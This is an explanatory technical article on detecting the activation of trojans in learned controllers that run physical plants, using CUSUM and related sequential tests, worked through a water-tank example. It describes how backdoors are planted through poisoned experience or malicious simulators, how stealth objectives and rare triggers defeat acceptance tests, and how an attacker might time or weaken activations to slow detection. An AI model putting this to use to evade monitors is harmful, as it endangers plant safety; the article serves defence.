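# Detecting the activation of a trojan in a running plant controller with sequential statistical tests

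## Learned plant controllers, trojans and the moment of activation

A plant controller is a program that runs a physical process, such as a distillation column or a water network, by reading sensor measurements and sending commands to valves, pumps and breakers. Engineers write most controllers by hand. In a learned controller, also called a policy, training produces the function that turns measurements into commands, often a neural network. Someone who tampers with the training can insert a trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input pattern or condition, called the trigger, occurs. The activation is the time step at which the trigger first alters the controller's commands.

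Sequential statistical tests are one way to detect a trojan's activation while the plant is running. They process data one sample at a time and raise an alarm once the accumulated evidence of a change is strong enough. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which was developed for factory quality control in the 1950s. No published experiment appears to have run CUSUM against a trojaned plant controller. The available evidence comes from the theory of change detection, work on attacks against industrial control systems, and runtime defences for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

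### The control loop

Consider a water tank that supplies part of a town. Every ten seconds a learned controller receives two measurements, the water level and the current demand, and sends one command, the opening of the inlet valve. Water flows in through the valve and out to the customers, the level changes, and ten seconds later the controller receives the new measurements. In symbols,

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(q\,u_t - d_t)$$

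where $h_t$ is the level at step $t$, $u_t$ the valve opening between 0 and 1, $q$ the flow through a fully open valve, $d_t$ the demand, $A$ the area of the tank and $\Delta t$ the time between samples.

In this example, the tank has an area of 10 square metres, a rim at 4 metres, a target level of 3 metres and a valve that passes 100 litres a second when fully open. At the daytime demand of 50 litres a second, a half-open valve holds the level steady. If the controller then opens the valve fully and leaves it open, the level rises 5 centimetres per step and the tank overflows after 20 steps, or 200 seconds. At night, when demand falls to 20 litres a second, the same command fills the tank in just over two minutes. If the valve is stuck shut at the daytime demand, the tank empties in ten minutes.

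Each command changes the next measurement, so a bad command shows at once in the valve opening and a little later in the level. Normal changes in demand also move both quantities, as happens every morning when people get up.

### Where learned controllers run plants today

Real plants have run on learned controllers for several years. In March 2023 the chemical maker ENEOS Materials and the automation company Yokogawa jointly announced the official adoption of a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column, after a field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa (2025) then reported that several such agents were running in Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents directly control acid gas removal, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, and Cook (2025) gives the reported savings as 10–15% of amine and steam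 and about 5% of power. In November 2026 Yokogawa announced a version of its plant control system, CENTUM, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

Other vendors also sell closed-loop AI control. In *深度智控* (新华网, 2026), an interview from China's state news agency, one vendor's founder describes its use in data centres and semiconductor plants, though this is the seller's own account.

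*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary guidance on monitoring such systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies of six other countries. "Operational technology" means the hardware and software that run physical processes. The agencies advise owners to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of AI components, use anomaly detection, establish a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and set the thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and advise limiting its active control without a human in the loop. That limit is in tension with deployments like Fadhili, where less manual intervention is one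 of the claimed benefits.

CISA and its partners also tell owners to compare the rate of false positives with the base rate of true ones. This standard is hard to meet for trojans, because most plants will have no true activations. Their worked example of monitoring uses statistical process control, which includes CUSUM, but the system in that example predicts maintenance needs from read-only data, so a late alarm does little harm. The guidance sets no numerical limit on alarm delay or the false alarm rate for controllers.

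### How a trojan gets into a controller

An attacker has to reach something that the training depends on. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter the stored experience from which the controller learns. The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) has much less access. The victim downloads a ready-made policy and trains alongside it, and that policy can influence the victim only through its own legitimate moves.

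The route for a trojan most relevant to plant control is through the simulator. Developers first train a controller on a model of the plant so that it doesn't experiment on the live plant while half-trained. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, Yokogawa built a simulator for the Fadhili gas plant, trained and evaluated the agents on it, and only then connected them to the existing control system with its safety functions. Building the simulator in-house means fewer people could tamper with it, a protection that a team using an outside simulator lacks.

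Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, present Daze, an attack that plants a trojan through a malicious simulator and requires no knowledge of the victim's task or access to the rewards. The simulator behaves normally except when it occasionally presents the trigger, and then it makes the learner worse off for doing anything other than what the attacker wants. By maximising its reward, the learner picks up this hidden rule along with the real task. They prove, under a mild assumption, that any policy that is optimal in the doctored simulator both obeys the trigger and performs optimally on the honest task.

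They tested this on three standard simulated control tasks with continuous commands, like those sent to a valve, and on two robot tasks of their own. They counted an attempt as a success if every component of the command came within 0.2 of the attacker's target, on a scale from −1 to 1 in the standard tasks.

| Task, in simulation | Trigger produces target command | Normal return, trojaned | Normal return, clean |
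|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The return is the total reward over a run without the trigger, and higher is better. The trojaned policies score below the clean ones on three tasks and above them on two. The gap is smaller than one standard deviation of the trojaned policy's scores on four of the five tasks, and slightly larger on Half Cheetah. The trigger also worked when the team ran the two robot policies on physical machines. The wheeled robot accelerated into a collision and almost never turned, while the other swerved sharply, crashed and dropped its ball. Recordings of the wheeled robot's speed and turning rate show clearly different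 distributions with and without the trigger, which is the kind of difference a sequential test relies on. This case is easy to detect, though. For the standard tasks, Rathbun and colleagues chose an extreme target, every command at −1, because it makes the simulated robots fall over or stop. A target close to ordinary commands would produce a smaller difference.

The percentages in the table measure how reliably the trigger works, not how much performance falls after activation. Liu and colleagues found that, with triggers in 3% of the training data, activation cut the victim's average cumulative reward by more than 80%. However, their main experiments are two-player competitive games with discrete moves, and the figure does not carry over to a valve. In a plant, the effect of an activation depends on the physics, and the tank loses its metre of headroom in 200 seconds regardless of the reward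 function.

### Brief, sustained and sequence-based triggers

Ma and colleagues separate backdoors that act on single commands from those that switch the controller to a different goal. A trojan that acts on single commands ties each trigger to one target command, and the effect lasts as long as the trigger is present. In the tank, one triggered step opens the valve fully for ten seconds and raises the level by 5 centimetres. The controller then returns to normal and brings the level back down. This brief activation does the tank no harm, but a single command to open a breaker on a power line might do all the damage the attacker wanted. The attacker can also create a long disturbance by repeating the trigger at every step or at chosen moments.

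A single trigger can also cause a sustained activation by switching the controller to an alternative policy. The controller needs some memory to keep following that policy after the trigger has gone. It then keeps the valve open, or starts to hold the tank at 3.9 metres instead of 3, and the evidence of activation grows with every sample.

Sequence-based triggers spread the pattern over time. In Liu and colleagues' design, a fixed series of moves by another participant sets off a fixed series of $g$ commands from the victim, which follows its normal policy before and after those $g$ steps. At the tank, the equivalent would be a large downstream customer whose water draw goes up, down and up again in a particular rhythm. Each demand reading would be ordinary, so the trigger could be recognized only from the order of the readings. The monitor has a window of $g$ samples in which to observe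 the wrong commands.

### False readings and real conditions

A trigger may reach the controller as a false sensor value or as a real state of the plant. Ma and colleagues let the attacker perturb what the controller observes. At the tank, the attacker might forge a demand reading of 73.1 litres a second while the true demand stays at 50. A second flow meter on another cable would disagree with the first, giving evidence of the forgery before the valve moves. But the forgery can also mislead the monitor if it reads the same meter as the controller.

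When the trigger is a real physical condition, all the sensor readings are correct. Rathbun and colleagues' physical robots responded to a trigger that was in front of their depth cameras, and in the tank the downstream customer does draw the water. Cross-checking instruments finds no fault, because only the command is wrong. A real condition may also arise by accident, without an attacker doing anything at the time.

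Rathbun and colleagues define triggered states as lying outside the set of states the plant normally visits, so a check for never-before-seen inputs could in principle detect them. Ma and colleagues count triggered states among the normal states, and an attacker who picks such a trigger defeats that check.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Both papers build stealth into the attacker's objective. Write $\pi$ for a clean policy and $\pi^\dagger$ for the trojaned one. In Ma and colleagues' version the attacker tries to make

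$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

as small as possible over all states $s$ that contain no trigger, where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions of commands are. To the extent that the attacker succeeds, an acceptance test without the trigger has nothing to find, however long it runs.

The tester is also unlikely to hit the trigger by chance. Suppose three particular demand readings in a row activate the tank's trojan, and the meter shows tenths of a litre between 20 and 80 litres a second. There are then 601 possible readings and about 217 million possible triples. If test readings were independent and equally likely, the expected wait at one reading every ten seconds would be about 69 years. Real demand is smoother than that, so some triples are common and others practically impossible, and the attacker chooses which triple to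 use as the trigger.

Inspecting the training is also difficult. Rathbun and colleagues note that their malicious simulator's interference resembles domain randomisation, the standard practice of varying a simulator's conditions to make a policy robust. Most existing run-time defences need clean data as a baseline, and a team whose only simulator is malicious has none. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the team can inspect, but add that inspection can fail. Ma and colleagues found two defences borrowed from other areas of deep learning ineffective. All these results come from games, simulated bodies and small robots. A factory's acceptance tests might be stricter than a benchmark score, but they would still have to include the trigger to expose the trojan.

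### The detection task

What remains is to watch the controller at work. Call the unknown activation step $\nu$. At each step $t$ the monitor receives a new sample $x_t$ and must either raise an alarm or wait for the next one, using only $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Let $T$ be the step at which it alarms. If $T < \nu$, the alarm is false. Otherwise the detection delay is $T - \nu$, and the alarm is useful only if

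$$(T - \nu) + R < D$$

where $R$ is the time the plant needs to respond and $D$ is the time to damage, all in steps. If the daytime tank takes 40 seconds to hand over to a fallback controller and stop the rise, the monitor has fewer than 16 steps in which to make up its mind. It may also have to wait indefinitely, because a clean controller has no $\nu$ at all. At one sample every ten seconds it makes about 3.2 million decisions a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each step would produce about three a year.

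The monitor may have access to three kinds of data:

- Measurements from the plant, here the level and the demand. These reveal a harmful command only after the water has begun to respond.
- Commands from the controller. These change at the activation itself, but the monitor needs some idea of what a clean controller would have done in the same state.
- The network's internals, meaning the activity of its artificial neurons. A vendor may keep these closed, and Ma and colleagues present plots of neuron activity as part of the evidence that their backdoors are stealthy.

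Sequential tests for trojan activation depend on data and components that the attacker must not control. Either the level sensor or at least one independent sensor must give untampered readings. The record of commands should come from the valve, not the controller's own log, because a compromised controller could log one valve opening and send another. If the monitor compares commands with a reference policy, a trusted model of clean behaviour, that model must have a different origin from the controller's, because a reference trained in the same doctored simulator could carry the same trojan and produce the same bad commands. The attacker must also be unable to tamper with the monitor's code and hardware, or with the fallback controller that runs the tank after an alarm.

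## How CUSUM and likelihood-ratio tests accumulate evidence of a change

The simplest monitor compares each reading with a fixed limit. Suppose it receives one reading $x_t$ a second, such as the gap between the valve opening and the opening expected in the plant's current state. The readings are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal running, and we assume for now that they are independent and Gaussian. If the operators tolerate one false alarm in 30 days, only one reading in 2.59 million may exceed the limit by chance, which puts the limit at 4.94 standard deviations.

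If a trojan then raises the mean by one standard deviation, each reading has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of exceeding the limit. Because the fixed limit is applied to each reading separately, the alarm comes after about seven hours on average. Averaging the readings would reveal the shift within minutes, since the average of 100 normal readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and a shift of 1 is ten times that.

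Walter Shewhart's control charts, which factories adopted in the 1920s and 1930s, work this way, using either single readings or the averages of small batches. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes their weakness as "information loss", because they ignore past observations. It also reports that, for a given false alarm rate, a Shewhart chart has the highest probability of detecting a change on the same sample at which the change occurs. A Shewhart chart may therefore be enough to detect a trojan that throws the valve from half open to fully open, but detecting small lasting shifts requires a test that also uses past observations.

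### The log-likelihood ratio

Write $f_0$ for the probability density of a reading before activation and $f_1$ for its density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading is

$$z_t = \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

A reading's score, its log-likelihood ratio $z_t$, is positive when the reading is more probable after the change than before it, and negative when it is less probable. For a Gaussian reading whose mean rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, the score is $z_t = \delta\,(x_t - \delta/2)$. With $\delta = 1$, a reading of 1.5 has a score of +1, so it is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable under the trojan, and a reading of 0 has a score of −0.5. The scores of independent readings add up because the logarithm turns the product of their probability ratios into a sum.

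The test works because of a property that the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* puts at the base of its whole treatment: the average of $z_t$ is negative before the change and positive after it, whatever the two distributions are, provided they differ. The average after the change is the information rate,

$$I = \mathbb{E}_1[z_t] = \int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx$$

also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the Gaussian shift it equals $\delta^2/2$.

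A change can provide evidence even if the mean stays the same. If a trojan makes the valve chatter, so that the readings keep their mean of 0 but double their standard deviation, then $z_t = 0.375\,x_t^2 - 0.693$ and $I$ is about 0.81 per reading, which is more than a one-standard-deviation shift in the mean provides. A test of the mean alone would detect little of this change.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

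Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) during the Second World War to reduce the number of items that inspectors had to examine. The inspector adds up $z_1 + z_2 + \dots$ and stops as soon as the sum leaves a band. Above the upper limit the inspector accepts $f_1$, and below the lower limit $f_0$. For a tolerated chance $\alpha$ of wrongly accepting $f_1$ and $\beta$ of wrongly accepting $f_0$, the limits are approximately

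$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error probabilities set at 1%, the limits are ±4.6. The SPRT then needs about ten readings on average to tell a mean of 0 from a mean of 1, while a test with a fixed sample size needs 22.

This test does not suit a plant monitor as it stands. It assumes that all readings come from $f_0$ or all from $f_1$, whereas a trojaned controller produces normal readings for weeks and then changes. The SPRT would accept $f_0$ within the first minute and stop. Removing the lower limit doesn't solve the problem, because the sum changes by an average of −0.5 per second and falls to about −43,200 after one clean day. Once the trojan activates, the sum needs another day to climb back to zero.

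### Page's recursion

The statistician E. S. Page published the remedy in 1954: whenever the SPRT accepts $f_0$, start a new one. Page also suggested putting the lower limit at zero, a choice that later proofs confirmed as optimal. The repeated test then becomes a single line of arithmetic, the CUSUM recursion:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad S_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

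Here $h$ without a subscript is the alarm threshold, not the water level of the tank model.

The same formula also follows from treating the activation step as unknown. If activation occurred at step $k$, the evidence for it is the sum $z_k + \dots + z_t$. Because $k$ is unknown, the monitor uses the largest such sum over all $k$, or zero if every sum is negative. Each new reading adds the same $z_t$ to every existing sum, so the best candidate for $k$ remains the best unless its sum drops below zero, in which case the monitor resets to zero and starts again from the next reading. The monitor therefore has to store only one number, and the last step at which $S_t$ was zero gives an estimate of when the activation occurred.

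The following ten readings illustrate the recursion for $\delta = 1$, which gives $z_t = x_t - 0.5$. A low threshold of $h = 4$ keeps the example short. The mean rises from 0 to 1 at step 5.

| Step $t$ | Reading $x_t$ | Score $z_t$ | CUSUM $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
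| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5, alarm |

The alarm comes at step 10, five steps after activation, although no reading reaches 2 standard deviations. The slightly high reading at step 3 raises the sum above zero, but the next reading returns it to zero. The low reading at step 8 reduces the sum but leaves it above zero. The sum is last zero at step 4, which correctly places the activation at step 5.

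### False alarms and delay

Two averages measure how well such a test performs: the mean time between false alarms and the average detection delay. The first, which statisticians call the average run length, is the average time to an alarm when the controller is clean and the monitor restarts from zero after each alarm. Raising $h$ lengthens both averages, but at very different rates.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a short proof for the false alarms. Before activation the average of $e^{z_t}$ is exactly 1, because

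$$\int \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,f_0(x)\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1$$

The quantity $e^{z_1 + \dots + z_t}$ therefore behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game that starts with one unit. A gambler in a fair game has a chance of at most $1/c$ of ever multiplying the stake by $c$, so each attempt to climb from zero to $h$ succeeds with probability at most $e^{-h}$. On average it takes at least $e^h$ attempts before one succeeds, and every attempt uses at least one reading. Hence

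$$\text{mean time between false alarms} \ \ge\ e^{h} \text{ readings}$$

After activation the sum rises by $I$ per reading on average, so it needs about $h/I$ readings to reach the threshold:

$$\text{detection delay} \ \approx\ \frac{h}{I}$$

The exact average differs a little, mainly because the sum usually overshoots $h$. CUSUM's average detection delay is longest when the trojan activates while $S_t$ is zero, since any evidence left over from earlier readings brings the alarm forward.

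False alarms thus become exponentially rarer as $h$ rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to $h$. Xie and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a simulated shift of 0.1 standard deviations at step 500, which is invisible on a plot of the raw data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 readings after the change, whereas a threshold of 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was luckily short, since $h/I$ for these settings is 400 readings.

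### One false alarm in 30 days

At one reading per second, there are 2.59 million readings in 30 days. Setting $e^h$ equal to that number gives $h = \ln(2{,}592{,}000) \approx 14.8$, and dividing $h$ by the information rate gives the approximate delay.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Information rate $I$ per reading | CUSUM delay, $h/I$ | Delay with a fixed limit of 4.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
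| 1 | 0.5 | 30 seconds | 7 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 minutes | 2.6 days |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 8 minutes | 8.6 days |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, because $I$ depends on the square of $\delta$. An attacker who can accept a weaker effect therefore has much more time before detection. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Reducing them from one every 30 days to one a year raises $h$ to 17.3 and adds only five seconds to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift.

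The sampling interval also affects the detection delay. The tank's monitor receives a reading every ten seconds, or 259,200 in 30 days, which lowers the threshold to 12.5. Detecting a one-standard-deviation shift then takes 25 readings, but they span more than four minutes. Faster sampling helps only while the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in earlier ones, and closely spaced plant measurements often reflect the same disturbance.

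The bound $e^h$ is also conservative. Wang and Xie derive a sharper approximation that multiplies $e^h$ by a constant, which is about 6 for a Gaussian shift of one standard deviation. A monitor with $h = 14.8$ would therefore raise a false alarm about twice a year, rather than the once a month that the bound suggests. An engineer who trusts the Gaussian model could lower the threshold by almost 2 and detect the shift nearly four seconds sooner. For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, setting the threshold from the sharper approximation saves about two minutes.

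### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Page found the recursion by intuition. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, optimal and nearly optimal procedures came to prominence only between the 1950s and the 1970s. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, stated the problem in a form that allows a proof. Consider all tests whose mean time between false alarms is at least $\gamma$, and judge each by its worst-case delay:

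$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(T-\nu+1)^{+} \,\big|\, x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\big]$$

The worst-case delay is the average delay for the least favourable activation step $\nu$ and the least favourable readings before it. The extra 1 appears because Lorden counts the activation sample itself. Lorden showed that when $\gamma$ is large, no test can have a worst-case delay much below $\ln\gamma / I$, and that CUSUM attains this limit. Moustakides (1986) then showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every false alarm rate, not only when $\gamma$ is large.

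Critics often call Lorden's criterion pessimistic, because natural changes rarely begin at the worst moment. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages the detection delay over the readings before the change, provided that they have not already caused an alarm. Lorden's pessimism is an advantage for detecting trojans, because an attacker with access to the monitor's readings could wait until $S_t$ is zero before presenting the trigger, and the worst-case delay already includes this case.

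The theorems assume that the readings are independent, that the designer knows both $f_0$ and $f_1$ exactly, and that the change is permanent. These assumptions may all fail for a trojaned plant controller, because feedback through the plant makes each reading depend on earlier ones, and the attacker chooses $f_1$ and can end the activation after a few steps.

Tze Leung Lai relaxed the independence assumption in 1998. In Lai's version, as Xie and colleagues describe it, the densities of each reading are conditional on all earlier readings:

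$$z_t = \ln\frac{f_1(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{f_0(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

If the average of these scores after the change converges to a constant $I$, the same CUSUM recursion detects the change with a delay of about $\ln\gamma / I$, and no test has a shorter delay when false alarms are rare. This result covers feedback loops, but it requires a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones. If the model leaves out part of the dependence between readings, the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds.

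### Shiryaev's test and the Shiryaev–Roberts test

CUSUM treats the activation step as unknown and says nothing about how likely an activation is. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian test starts from a probability $\rho$ that the activation occurs at any given step, if it has not occurred before. The monitor then computes the probability $p_t$ that the controller has already been activated, given all the readings so far, and raises an alarm when $p_t$ is high enough. It does so by updating

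$$R_t = \frac{1 + R_{t-1}}{1-\rho}\,e^{z_t}, \qquad R_0 = 0, \qquad \text{where } \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \rho\,R_t$$

If the prior is right, this test has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Its output is also easy to interpret, because an operator can act on a 50% probability of activation more readily than on a CUSUM value of 14.8.

The prior activation rate $\rho$ is hard to choose because nobody has data from which to estimate it, though the detection delay is not very sensitive to it. Suppose an engineer expects one activation in ten years, or $\rho \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$ per second. For $p_t$ to reach 50%, $R_t$ must reach about 315 million, which takes about 39 seconds for a one-standard-deviation shift. If the engineer thinks activations are a hundred times rarer, reaching 50% takes nine seconds longer.

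Letting $\rho$ go to zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts test, which needs no prior:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e^{z_t}, \qquad \text{alarm when } R_t \ge A$$

Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible activation steps, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. When no trojan is active, the sum $R_t$ grows by 1 per reading on average, so an alarm threshold of $A$ gives a mean time between false alarms of at least $A$ readings.

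When false alarms are rare, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both have a delay of about $\ln\gamma / I$, and each needs only one stored number. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's worst-case delay, while Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for the average delay to a change that comes long after the monitor started, following many false alarms and restarts. The Shiryaev–Roberts criterion suits a long-running plant monitor if the trojan's activation time is unrelated to the monitor's state. Lorden's criterion is closer to the case of an attacker who picks the moment.

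According to the same paper, the two thresholds are not interchangeable. On the ten readings above, $R_t$ reaches 109 at step 9, so a Shiryaev–Roberts test with $A = e^4 \approx 55$ raises the alarm one step before CUSUM. But it also raises more false alarms, about one per 100 readings, compared with fewer than one per 300 for CUSUM at $h = 4$.

### When the trojan's effect is unknown

A defender can estimate $f_0$ from recordings of normal operation, but has no recording of the active trojan from which to estimate $f_1$. Instead, $f_1$ is usually chosen to represent the smallest shift worth detecting. A wrong guess lengthens the detection delay, but the bound on false alarms still holds because the fair-game argument works for any density in place of $f_1$.

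For a Gaussian CUSUM designed for a shift of $\delta_1$, the average score under a true shift of $\delta$ is $\delta_1(\delta - \delta_1/2)$, which is zero when the true shift is half the designed one. With $h = 14.8$, a test designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about four minutes to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with two minutes for a test designed for 0.5. If the true shift is 0.25, the sum drifts downwards even after activation, and random variation takes more than six hours on average to push it over the threshold. Designing for too small a shift delays detection much less. A test designed for 0.25 detects a shift of one standard deviation in 68 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for a test designed for that shift.

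When the size of the shift is unknown, the detector can run one CUSUM for each of several candidate shifts and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. Six would cover shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations in both directions, since a trojan may close the valve as well as open it. Together they could produce up to six times as many false alarms as one CUSUM, so each threshold must rise by $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ to keep the 30-day false-alarm guarantee. That adds less than four seconds to the detection delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation and just under a minute for a shift of 0.25.

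**The generalized likelihood-ratio (GLR) test.** The GLR test takes the idea to its limit. It searches over every possible activation step and every possible size of the change:

$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ln\frac{f_\theta(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown size. When the list of possible changes is finite, this is the same as the parallel CUSUMs, as the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out. For a Gaussian mean that may shift by any amount, the best $\theta$ is the average of the readings since step $k$, and *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the resulting statistic in closed form:

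$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\ \frac{\big(\sum_{i=k}^{t} x_i\big)^2}{2\,(t-k+1)}$$

In the ten readings above, the last six give the maximum at step 10. They sum to 7.5, so $G_{10} = 56.25/12 \approx 4.7$, with an estimated activation at step 5 and an estimated shift of 1.25. The test does not require choosing a minimum size of change. But because it also fits a shift to the noise in readings taken before any activation, it needs a higher threshold than CUSUM for the same false alarm rate.

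Computation is the larger problem because $G_t$ generally has no recursive formula. After 30 days, the monitor would have to search 2.59 million candidate steps every second. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) describes a shortcut due to Lorden for changes above a minimum size. The monitor runs an ordinary CUSUM for the smallest such change and searches only the steps since that CUSUM last returned to zero. In clean operation, there are usually few of these steps. The monitor can also limit the search to a recent window.

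A **mixture test** averages the likelihood ratio over possible changes, using weights the designer chooses in advance, instead of picking the best-fitting change. Because a weighted average of probability densities is itself a density, the bound of $e^h$ holds without a higher threshold. However, the likelihood ratio for the true change counts only in proportion to its weight. For a finite list of changes, both the mixture and GLR versions of CUSUM have delays within a constant of the best possible when false alarms are rare. Over a continuous range of sizes, mixtures, like GLR, have no general recursion.

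A fourth approach, adaptive CUSUM, estimates $f_1$ from recent readings and uses the estimate in Page's recursion. In a recent version, Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026, *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*) predict the next reading from the last 2 readings, the last 4, the last 8 and so on, then blend the predictions, giving the most weight to the windows whose predictions have been most accurate lately. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the blended density to $f_0$. Since the monitor fixes the prediction before the reading arrives, the fair-game argument still applies, and the mean time between false alarms is at least $e^h$.

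Imperfect prediction slows the growth of the sum. Halme and colleagues show that the average score after the change equals $I$ minus the divergence between the true density and the predicted one. In the simplest case, a Gaussian mean estimated as the average of the last $w$ readings, this loss is $1/(2w)$ once all the readings in the window come from after the activation. The sum rises only if

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2} > \frac{1}{2w}, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad w > \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

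A shift of one standard deviation needs a window of 2 readings, but a shift of 0.25 needs more than 16. Their theorem, which concerns the limit of very rare false alarms, uses windows up to about the size of $h$. For one false alarm in 30 days, those windows are 2, 4, 8 and 16 readings. Even the longest is too short for a shift of 0.25 in this simple case, because at $w = 16$ the loss cancels the whole gain. Their simulations, which compared this method with several fixed windows run in parallel, used windows of up to 128 readings. The version that adjusts how quickly the weights shift had the shortest delay at every false alarm rate they tried, with both 5 and 100 data streams. All the data were independent and Gaussian.

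The table below compares what each method needs, using the figures above and the computing requirements reported by Wang and Xie and by Halme and colleagues.

| Test | What the designer specifies about readings after activation | Delay beyond $\ln\gamma / I$ | Work per new reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts | The exact distribution | A constant if it is right, possibly hours if it is wrong | Constant |
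| $m$ parallel CUSUMs | A list of $m$ distributions | Up to $(\ln m)/I$ if the true one is on the list | $m$ updates |
| GLR | A family, such as a Gaussian with unknown mean | Small compared with $\ln\gamma$ | Grows with running time, or with its logarithm in some one-parameter families |
| Predictive-mixture CUSUM | A family, or only a smooth density | Of order $(\ln\ln\gamma)^2$ for common families, more for a smooth density | One prediction per window |

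### Tests that need no distribution

The readings from a plant may fit no convenient family. The common practical answer is a nonparametric CUSUM, which replaces the log-likelihood ratio with any score $y_t$ that tends to rise when something is wrong, such as the absolute size of a residual:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + y_t - c)$$

The drift allowance $c$ must be above the normal average of $y_t$, so that the sum keeps falling back to zero, and below the average after activation. The detection delay is then about the threshold divided by the new average minus $c$, that is, $\text{threshold}/(\text{new average} - c)$. Setting $y_t = x_t$ and $c = \delta/2$ gives the Gaussian CUSUM on a different scale.

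The designer loses the bound $e^h$, which depends on the score being a true log-likelihood ratio. If large readings are more common than the Gaussian model allows, false alarms can be far more frequent than planned. The threshold can instead be set from recorded data, but collecting ten false alarms at a rate of one every 30 days requires 300 days of clean operation.

*E-detectors* (2022) recovers the false-alarm guarantee with a class of monitoring statistics whose average in clean running never exceeds the number of readings so far. If an alarm is raised when such a statistic reaches a threshold $b$, the mean time between false alarms is at least $b$ readings. This bound involves no approximation and doesn't require a specified distribution. Both $e^{S_t}$ for a true CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic belong to this class. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential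 change detection* (2026) adds detectors for bounded readings and for a Gaussian mean with unknown variance, among others, and proves that their delays are the shortest possible in the limit under suitable assumptions.

A valve's opening always lies between 0 and 1, so a test for bounded readings suits it. Let $y_t$ be the absolute gap between the actual and the expected opening, and suppose that in clean running its mean, given the past, never exceeds 0.05. The factor $1 + 5\,(y_t - 0.05)$ is then always positive and its mean, given the past, is at most 1, so its logarithm can serve as the score in Page's recursion and the bound $e^h$ still holds. If a trojan fully opens a valve that should be half open, the gap is 0.5 and each reading adds $\ln 3.25 \approx 1.18$, so the sum passes 14.8 after 13 readings. The designer has to justify only the 0.05 limit and need not assume that the readings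 are independent.

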